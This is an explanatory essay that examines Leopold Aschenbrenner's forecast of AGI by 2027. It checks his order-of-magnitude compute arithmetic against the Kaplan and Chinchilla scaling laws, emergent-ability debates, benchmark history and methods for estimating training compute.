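# Scaling, the GPT Series and the Forecast of Human-Level AI by 2027

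## The forecast and its arithmetic

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where artificial intelligence was heading. The opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts that by the end of 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though Aschenbrenner used his own definition.

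He reached the date by extrapolation. Between 2019 and 2023 OpenAI's GPT models went from barely coherent paragraphs to high marks in school-leaving exams. Aschenbrenner estimated how much more computing power, and how much better methods, had gone into that improvement. He then estimated that developers would add about as much again by the end of 2027, and inferred that ability would rise about as far again. The essays found readers among investors, researchers and policymakers in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*

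### Language models and the GPT series

A language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to come next in a passage. It can write at length by adding its prediction to the passage and predicting again. It works in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A token covers about four characters, according to an OpenAI figure cited in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

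A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. Each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP, single operations such as one addition or multiplication. They call the total for a model its training compute.

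Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. If a user types a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers might train the model towards answers that human raters prefer, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a base model that has had this kind of post-training. An agent also takes a series of actions to finish a task, such as running code, reading the error message, correcting the code and running it again.

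OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and described its method as close to GPT-2's, with a larger model, more varied data and longer training. Brown and colleagues did not train GPT-3 further for particular tasks. They typed an instruction, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, better than any earlier model that had trained on the task and also had to answer from memory. It could do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word after seeing one definition, but it struggled with some reading tests and with judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found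 that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, which makes it tempting to extrapolate to larger models.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. The model outscored the vast majority of high-school students on tests such as the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

Aschenbrenner compared each model to a child at a different stage. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles hardly beat three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 was like an elementary-school pupil, able to correct grammar and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 was like a bright high-school student who could write and debug code and work through competition mathematics. He called the comparison "highly imperfect" and conceded that GPT-4 was far better than a high-school student at some tasks and incapable of others. The forecast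 still relies on the comparison, because he used it to describe how large the jump from 2019 to 2023 was.

### The author and his interests

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class in 2021. His website lists research on long-run economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In between, he worked at the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to his account in The New Atlantis, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak.

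Although Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, he wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the introduction to the series, that he had drawn on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The main numbers come from published estimates, so outsiders can check them.

He also had a financial stake in the trend. Alongside the essays, he launched an investment firm focused on AGI, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, invested heavily in the chip makers, data centres and power companies that gain when AI spending grows. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, put its size at $1.5 billion in October 2025.

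By the summer of 2026 the fund was many times larger. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, put it at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, put it at more than $20 billion. In July 2026 AI-related shares fell sharply. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, and it sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel to repay its lenders. Roytburg reported that the fund kept about $10 billion and was down 67% for the month but still up 80% for the year. In November Hedgeweek reported that Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch, again with borrowed money, and that the fund held a stake worth about $5 billion in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

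So Aschenbrenner gains when investors expect AI to keep growing fast, and a reader may reasonably discount his confidence for that reason. The collapse in July is weak evidence about the forecast, because a fund with that much borrowing can fail after a few bad weeks in the market even if its owner is right about the next three years.

### What he forecast

Aschenbrenner expected another jump in ability, as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in the four years after GPT-4, a period he took to end at the end of 2027. He also expected the models to become more like co-workers than better chatbots. He described a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that would join a company as a new employee does, message colleagues, use the company's software, and work alone for weeks to finish a large project. Such an agent would need background knowledge of the company, the ability to think for much longer,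 and the use of an ordinary computer.

He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, a job he and his friends held. He complained that others were lowering the bar until a very good chatbot would count. But a few lines earlier, he had described the systems of 2027 as able to automate nearly all cognitive jobs, meaning any job a person could do remotely. That is a much larger claim, because a model might do excellent machine-learning research and still be a poor accountant or negotiator.

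Aschenbrenner linked the two claims by arguing that once models can automate AI research, millions of copies could compress a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. That progress would then remove whatever still kept the models from doing other work. He therefore treated the researcher's job as the threshold that matters. He allowed that robotics might take longer, and that law and medicine might adopt the technology slowly because of regulation or social choice. The narrower claim could come true by the end of 2027 while people still did most remote jobs, so anyone scoring the forecast then will have to decide which claim to score.

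His confidence also rises as the chapter goes on. He begins by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". After adding up the trends he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", then warns in the next paragraph that the error bars are large. He closes by asking readers to take the possibility extremely seriously. The first phrase could describe a one-in-four chance, while the second suggests that AGI will arrive by then unless something intervenes. He never attaches a probability to either, and the calculation between them produces a range of computing power, which gives no reason to prefer the firmer wording.

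### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. The unit is convenient because multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. If a developer uses 100 times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit of it 100 times as effective, the developer gains 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs, or a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner defined effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less compute to reach a given level of performance.

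For physical compute he took estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field:

- about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2
- about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3
- between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4

He put the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. The lowest GPT-4 figure is 2,000 times the GPT-2 figure, so the bottom of his range is slightly high, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

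Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe. Epoch AI's studies suggested a long-run gain of about half an OOM a year, or 2 OOMs over four years. Aschenbrenner lowered the bottom of his range to 1 OOM because GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2, and because GPT-4 finished training in 2022, which left only about two years for new methods to accumulate.

He thought 2 more OOMs of physical compute "very likely" by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster (a group of linked chips that trains one model) costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms he estimated 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. The table gives the estimates from Situational Awareness in OOMs. Its last column multiplies his headline rates for compute and algorithms, half an OOM a year each, by four years.

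| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 | Headline rates × 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) | 2 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) | 4 |
| Total as a factor | 30,000 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 million (best guess 100,000) | 10,000 |
| Unhobbling, outside the total | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent | no figure |

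### Whether the sum comes to five

Aschenbrenner's ranges add up correctly, but his best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 100,000 times, does not follow from his headline rates. At half an OOM a year each, compute and algorithms together give 4 OOMs in four years, or 10,000 times. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, so a total of 5 requires 3 OOMs of physical compute. That would take the $100 billion cluster he called only plausible. The compute increase he called very likely is 2 OOMs, which brings the total to 4.

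That missing OOM is a factor of ten. To convey the scale of the change, Aschenbrenner supposed that GPT-4 took three months to train and wrote that a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same level in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a 100,000-fold gain would cut the training time to a little over a minute, while a 10,000-fold gain would cut it to about 13 minutes.

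Much of the gap closes if the count starts earlier. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner counted the growth of compute from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. From then to the end of 2027 is about five years and four months, which at one OOM a year gives 5.3 OOMs. That figure is slightly too high, because a model on sale at the end of 2027 must have finished training some time before. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. Counting from its release in March 2023 to a release in December 2027 gives 4.8 OOMs, close to his best guess, but that period is nearly five years rather than the forecast's "four years".

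The later chapter does not solve the problem of money, however. It schedules the cluster for 2 extra OOMs for around 2026, with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips and a gigawatt of power. The cluster for 3 extra OOMs comes around 2028, after the forecast's deadline, and needs ten gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars. His own trend line puts physical compute at the end of 2027 between the two, so algorithms must contribute slightly more than the 2 OOMs he expected.

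Whether the total is 4 or 5 OOMs matters because Aschenbrenner compared it with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Five more OOMs would be a jump of about that size. Four would fall short of even his lowest estimate for the earlier jump, as would the lower half of his forecast range, from 3 to 4.5 OOMs.

Aschenbrenner expected physical compute to grow by 100 to 1,000 times after GPT-4, less than the 3,000 to 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He explained that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 as a fairly small experiment and could fill an existing data centre for GPT-3, which added about 2 OOMs in a single year. After that, each new model needed a new and much larger cluster. To keep the total similar, he relied more on algorithms, which supply 2 of the 5 OOMs in his best guess, up from between a fifth and a little over a third of the earlier jump. This makes the forecast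 harder to meet and also harder to check, because outsiders can estimate a cluster's compute from its chips and power supply, but the leading laboratories, as he noted, had stopped publishing their efficiency gains.

### What the count leaves out

Unhobbling is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a base model use abilities it already has. Examples include training on human ratings, step-by-step reasoning, and tools such as a web browser. In an early OpenAI experiment, raters liked the answers of a small model trained on human ratings about as much as those of a base model more than 100 times larger. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested several unhobbling changes on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks, the version with OpenAI's post-training at release completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and supporting software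 completed nearly 40%.

He left these gains out of the total because he had no common scale for them. A 100-fold gain in raters' preferences is not a 100-fold gain in mathematical skill, and Epoch AI's survey of such techniques found gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute, depending on the technique and the test. He judged them roughly as important as compute or algorithms, which was a fair reading of the evidence he had. The 5 OOMs describe a better base model, but the forecast's most valuable claim, the step from chatbot to co-worker, depends almost entirely on unhobbling, its least measurable part. He offered examples of unhobbling but did not estimate its rate.

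The count also needs a rule for turning compute into ability. Aschenbrenner's rule is that every OOM brings a predictable improvement. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, support this for prediction error, and he pointed to similarly smooth trends on some benchmarks. His last step has much less support. He reasoned that if 5 OOMs turned a preschooler into a high-school student, another 5 should carry the student past people with doctorates. But nobody has shown that the gap between a high-school student and an expert is the same size as the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student, or that the same amount of compute would close each. The New Atlantis made a related objection in 2025, that Aschenbrenner had in effect reduced general intelligence to success on exams and programming problems. If a researcher's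 job also requires something those tests don't measure, such as judging which question deserves a year of work, a model could reach expert level on the tests and still be unable to do the job.

### How he said it could fail

Aschenbrenner named several ways the forecast could go wrong and gave most attention to the shortage of data. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, held over 100 trillion, but simply removing duplicates left about 30 trillion, and much of the web is spam. Training a model on the same text repeatedly helps, but the benefit is almost gone after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner wrote that without a new approach, progress would level off despite the investment. He saw "a very real chance" of this but still expected the laboratories to avoid it by having models practise on problems and learn from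 their mistakes, as a student works through a textbook.

If data ran short, developers could build every cluster on time, reach all the OOMs in the table, and still get little improvement from the extra compute. They would discover this only by testing the finished models, because the OOM count would still match the forecast.

He also thought that unhobbling might stop short, leaving the world with expert chatbots but no AI co-workers, and that the long trend of improvement with scale might break. But he allowed that AGI could arrive before 2027 if some simple change let models think usefully for much longer. He did not say how likely any of these outcomes was. He thought that missing the date could mean a long delay, because spending on compute cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster costs a noticeable share of the economy. If the OOMs of this decade are not enough, the next ones will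 come much more slowly.

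## How added computing power turns into ability

The strongest evidence for Aschenbrenner's rule that every OOM brings a predictable improvement comes from text prediction, where researchers have measured the effect of compute closely enough to write it as a formula. The effect of better prediction on useful ability varies by task, and no formula converts better prediction into an equivalent school year or job title.

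### Compute and prediction error

Researchers score a model's predictions with a number called the loss. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 100%, the loss is 0, and if it was 14%, the loss is about 1.97. Averaging over many passages gives the model's overall loss, in units called nats. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because a writer's next word is not always predictable.

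Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as training grows. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Arranging the same number of parameters in a few wide layers or many narrow ones barely changed the loss. Model size, text and compute mattered a great deal, and the effect of each followed a power law, in which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same corresponding factor. For compute they found

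loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to their results, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each OOM lowers it by about 11%. The formula assumes that the developer has enough text and divides the compute well between a larger model and longer training.

Kaplan and colleagues also used a simple approximation for the compute itself. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the result takes about twice as many again, because the computer has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

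C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the estimate Aschenbrenner took from Epoch AI.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but they knew it had to, because the formula eventually takes the loss to zero. The formula also conflicted with their own rule for allocating compute. The rule called for very little extra text as models grew, so at some scale the formula would give a lower loss than that amount of text could support. They placed this point, very roughly, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of 1.7. GPT-3's training compute was about a third of that threshold, and GPT-4's was at least nine times the threshold by the estimates in Aschenbrenner's chapter. Extending the formula to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP gives a loss of 1.14, far below the level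 at which Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

They had no solid theoretical explanation for any of these laws. Six years later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no existing theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. They proposed a theory for cases where the amount of training text limits performance, and it matched the results of models they trained from scratch on two datasets. The compute laws, which matter most to the forecast, are still curves fitted to past training runs. The main reason to extend them is that they have held over such a wide range.

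### The Chinchilla correction

Under Kaplan's rule for allocating compute, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. After GPT-3, the largest models grew to as many as 530 billion parameters, while their training text stayed near 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that added compute is best used by increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2 times. DeepMind, Google's laboratory, based this on more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

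Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, when the learning rate was still too high for a run of that length. This made short training look worse than it was, so small runs seemed to need more text than they really did. As a result, the need for text appeared to grow slowly as runs got bigger. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller than Hoffmann's.

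To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. The team also made smaller changes to the training method, which may explain part of the gain, but in a separate test on models of 2.8 and 4.7 billion parameters, the smaller model trained on more text also did better.

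They summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss after pretraining.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N. The fitted values are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, so doubling the model's size cuts this term by about a fifth.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, D. The fitted values are B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, so doubling the text cuts this term by slightly less than a fifth.

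Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked those constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, refitted the formula, and got a much better match with E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. A lead author on the original paper confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because the team had averaged errors that it should have added up. The same mistake made the reported uncertainty interval far too narrow. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A separate reconstruction from the same chart, described in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), produced an interval more than forty times wider than the published one.

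The main finding held up in both checks. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while their published constants imply about 70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only minimises loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

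### The loss at three scales

The formula can be used to calculate how another hundredfold increase in compute should change the loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens. The compute is then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C / 120. With 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that gives 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, for which the published formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.094 + 0.179 = 1.96.

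The table shows the same calculation for roughly GPT-4's compute and for 100 times that amount, the increase Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027. The model sizes are calculated from the rule and are not the sizes of OpenAI's models.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3's compute) | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 1.96 | 1.99 |
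| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (near GPT-4's) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (100 times more) | 4.1 trillion | 82 trillion | 1.76 | 1.85 |

With the published constants, the loss falls by 0.13 between the first two rows and by 0.07 between the last two, although the second increase in compute is larger. Both calculations go well beyond the runs behind the formula, whose largest models had 16 billion parameters. At the largest scale, the published formula gives a loss of 1.76, which is below the refit's lower limit of 1.82 for any amount of compute. The last row also needs more text than Aschenbrenner thought the deduplicated public web could supply, and the formula doesn't account for this.

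The algorithmic efficiency gain from the Chinchilla rule also depends on the constants. Aschenbrenner put it at three times or more. With the published constants, a well-balanced run reaches the loss calculated for GPT-3 with about a third of the compute, which supports his figure. With the refitted constants, it needs about 60%, a gain of only 1.6 times at that scale.

### What a small fall in loss means

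Using 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only 4%, from 1.84 to 1.76, but most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. If this floor is 1.69, the removable part of the loss falls by about half, from 0.15 to 0.07. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the distance from the floor might be a better measure than the loss itself, and that even a small reduction in this distance might significantly improve quality.

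The loss is also an average over every token, and many tokens are easy to predict. Predicting the end of a common phrase counts as much as choosing the step that makes a proof work. A model could get much better at proofs while its average loss barely changed, because few tokens in its test text belong to proofs.

*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss also ignores how the right token ranks against the others. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 33% chance and a wrong answer 35%. If it always picks the most likely token, it gets the question wrong. Swapping the two probabilities hardly changes the loss, but the model now gets the question right every time.

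A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain on tests. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.06 below Gopher's by the published formula and about 0.03 below by the refit, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a large mixed collection of tasks. By the refit, another hundredfold increase in computing power after GPT-4 would lower the loss by about 0.05, which is similar to or larger than the drop from Gopher to Chinchilla. So the small numbers in the table are not evidence that scaling has stopped working. But they can't be used to predict which abilities will improve. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, where a developer looking only at the loss would have expected improvement.

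### What the GPT models could do

OpenAI's papers describe the abilities that came with falling loss. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, then tested the models on tasks they had not been trained to do. One was LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least the 50 tokens before it. Accuracy rose with model size from 46% to 55%, 60% and 63%, against a previous record of 59%. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it stressed that the model predicted Wikipedia, news and books better than models trained specifically on each.

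The gains were uneven even within that family of models. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on a test that asks for a missing common noun in a children's book, slightly below the 93.5% of the version half its size. It did much worse than earlier models on a dataset of sentences in shuffled order, where it couldn't benefit from its ability to use long passages.

GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, reached 76% on LAMBADA without examples in its prompt. On MMLU it answered 43.9% of questions correctly, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Random guessing scores 25%, the average human rater scored 34.5%, and experts averaged 89.8%. Brown and colleagues also found that human readers had trouble telling the model's news articles from ones people wrote.

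OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, where GPT-3.5, released less than a year earlier, had scored in about the bottom 10%. It also did well on many of the university-level Advanced Placement exams offered in American high schools. But it scored between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for students up to about age 16, and below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A person who scored near the top on the bar exam would probably do better on the school competition.

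The GPT-4 Technical Report contains some of the best evidence that a model's performance can be predicted before training. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success on short programming problems, measured by the average logarithm of the pass rates rather than the plain percentage. Aschenbrenner cites this trend, which covers a million-fold range of compute. But on one task, accuracy fell as models grew and then rose sharply with GPT-4. The task came from a competition to find tasks that larger models do worse on, and the smaller models' results gave no reason to expect the reversal.

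### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in what models could do. Two years later, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones didn't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems as training compute rose by orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

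If abilities generally arrive this way, the next model might do something that no trend suggested, and the one after that might still fail at the task that matters to a forecaster.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a five-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per token the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported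 on BIG-bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. By choosing a suitable score, they could also make image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

Aschenbrenner took their side. He wrote that scaling also shows up in benchmark results and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". This describes past results fairly, but it is less useful for forecasting than it seems. A nearly correct tax return is no use to someone who hired an agent to send out a correct one, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smooth measure helps predict that score only if researchers choose the measure in advance and know how partial scores convert into complete successes. The conversion is easy in the five-token example, which has a short answer and assumes that each token succeeds independently. Nobody has a similar rule for weeks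 of office work, where one early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

More recently, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, the loss falls smoothly, but some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. They trained a small neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the models' earlier scores and their loss on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. That is good accuracy for near-term planning, but the method relies on a record of how models have been improving at a task, so it has little to learn from when every model still scores zero.

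### The MATH forecasts

The strongest historical argument for expecting progress to continue, which Aschenbrenner used, concerns MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. Of the few people they also tested, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that simply making models larger would be impractical if existing trends continued, and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

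In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of the MATH benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several tests. Their average forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual best score was 50%, above the top of their range. They also underestimated progress on MMLU. The 73 forecasters expected a best score of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast more than a year early. On a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate tampering, however, progress was slower than forecast.

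Aschenbrenner concluded that "you should never bet against deep learning". The episode is good evidence that informed people can badly underestimate the next year of progress, but weaker evidence for counting OOMs, because the gain came only partly from the model's size. The model that reached 50% was Minerva, a Google system with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and prompted it to write out its working step by step. It also answered each question 64 times, which took far more compute, and submitted its most common answer. Aschenbrenner counts step-by-step working as unhobbling, outside the 5 OOMs. Hendrycks and colleagues were wrong about how soon progress would come and partly right that it would take more than size, although the extra methods were much simpler than their phrase "algorithmic advancements" suggests.

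Scores on the same test can rise considerably without a larger base model. GPT-4 solved 42.5% of MATH problems before release and 52.9% in early 2023, and Aschenbrenner credits later post-training with raising its score to about 72%. By mid-2024 the best systems scored over 90%, as high as the Olympiad medallist.

### The schoolchild scale

Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a bright high-school student reflects a real improvement. Between 2019 and 2023, models became better at nearly everything researchers tested, and GPT-4 could do useful work in many subjects where GPT-2 had failed. The comparison gives readers a better idea of how different the two models were than a fall in loss does.

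But each label averages results that would never occur together in one child. GPT-3, labelled an elementary-school pupil, beat the average human rater on MMLU's questions in law, medicine and economics. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but scored below most entrants in a mathematics competition for teenagers. On MATH, it scored slightly higher than the doctoral student when it was released. GPT-4 resembled a law graduate, a bright pupil or a weak one depending on the tests chosen, and the size of the jump from GPT-2 depends on that choice too.

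The steps differ in size in Aschenbrenner's figures. Going from preschool to elementary school took about 2 OOMs, nearly all of it physical compute. Going from elementary to high school took 2.5 to 4, because he assigned nearly all the algorithmic gain to that period. The larger second step may be reasonable, since it covers more years of school, but three labels chosen by eye cannot establish how many OOMs the next step will need.

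The Chinchilla formula shows why the argument is hard to settle. If effective compute is treated as ordinary training compute, the published constants give losses of 2.51, 1.84 and 1.72 at 2 × 10²⁰, 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The 5 OOMs leading up to GPT-4's scale lower the loss by 0.68, and the next 5 lower it by only 0.12. But each step divides the loss above the formula's floor, which is the part that scaling can remove, by about 5.6. Someone who believes that ability follows this removable part will expect another jump as large as the last one, while someone who believes that it follows the total loss will expect a much smaller one. The formula fits equally well either way, and neither measure has an obvious connection with the difference between a student and a scientist.

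In a second version of the comparison, Aschenbrenner described AI as growing up at about three times the speed of a child. At that rate, a system that was 17 in 2023 would be about 29 at the end of 2027, an age at which many researchers have recently finished a doctorate. But most 29-year-olds could not work as researchers, and those who can have spent years practising on unsolved problems while colleagues corrected them. Pretraining on more text may supply much of what they know, but there is no data on the scale about the rest, because every point comes from models that Aschenbrenner placed below that level.

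The gap could also be smaller than he assumed. A bright high-school student may already have most of the reasoning a researcher uses and lack mainly knowledge, which language models acquire easily. In that case, fewer than 5 OOMs would be enough.

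## How fast training compute has grown since GPT-4

Aschenbrenner expected the largest training runs at the end of 2027 to use 100 to 1,000 times as much physical compute as GPT-4 did. The leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from model sizes, chip counts, electricity supply and company accounts.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI models and their training compute. If a developer reports the compute, Epoch AI records that figure. Otherwise, according to its database guide, *Estimation*, it prefers to count the operations with the approximation Kaplan and colleagues used, 6 × parameters × tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the count includes only those.

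If the developer hides the model's size or its training text, the hardware may still give an estimate:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. For example, OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it trained an image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so assuming 30% utilisation, the run used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

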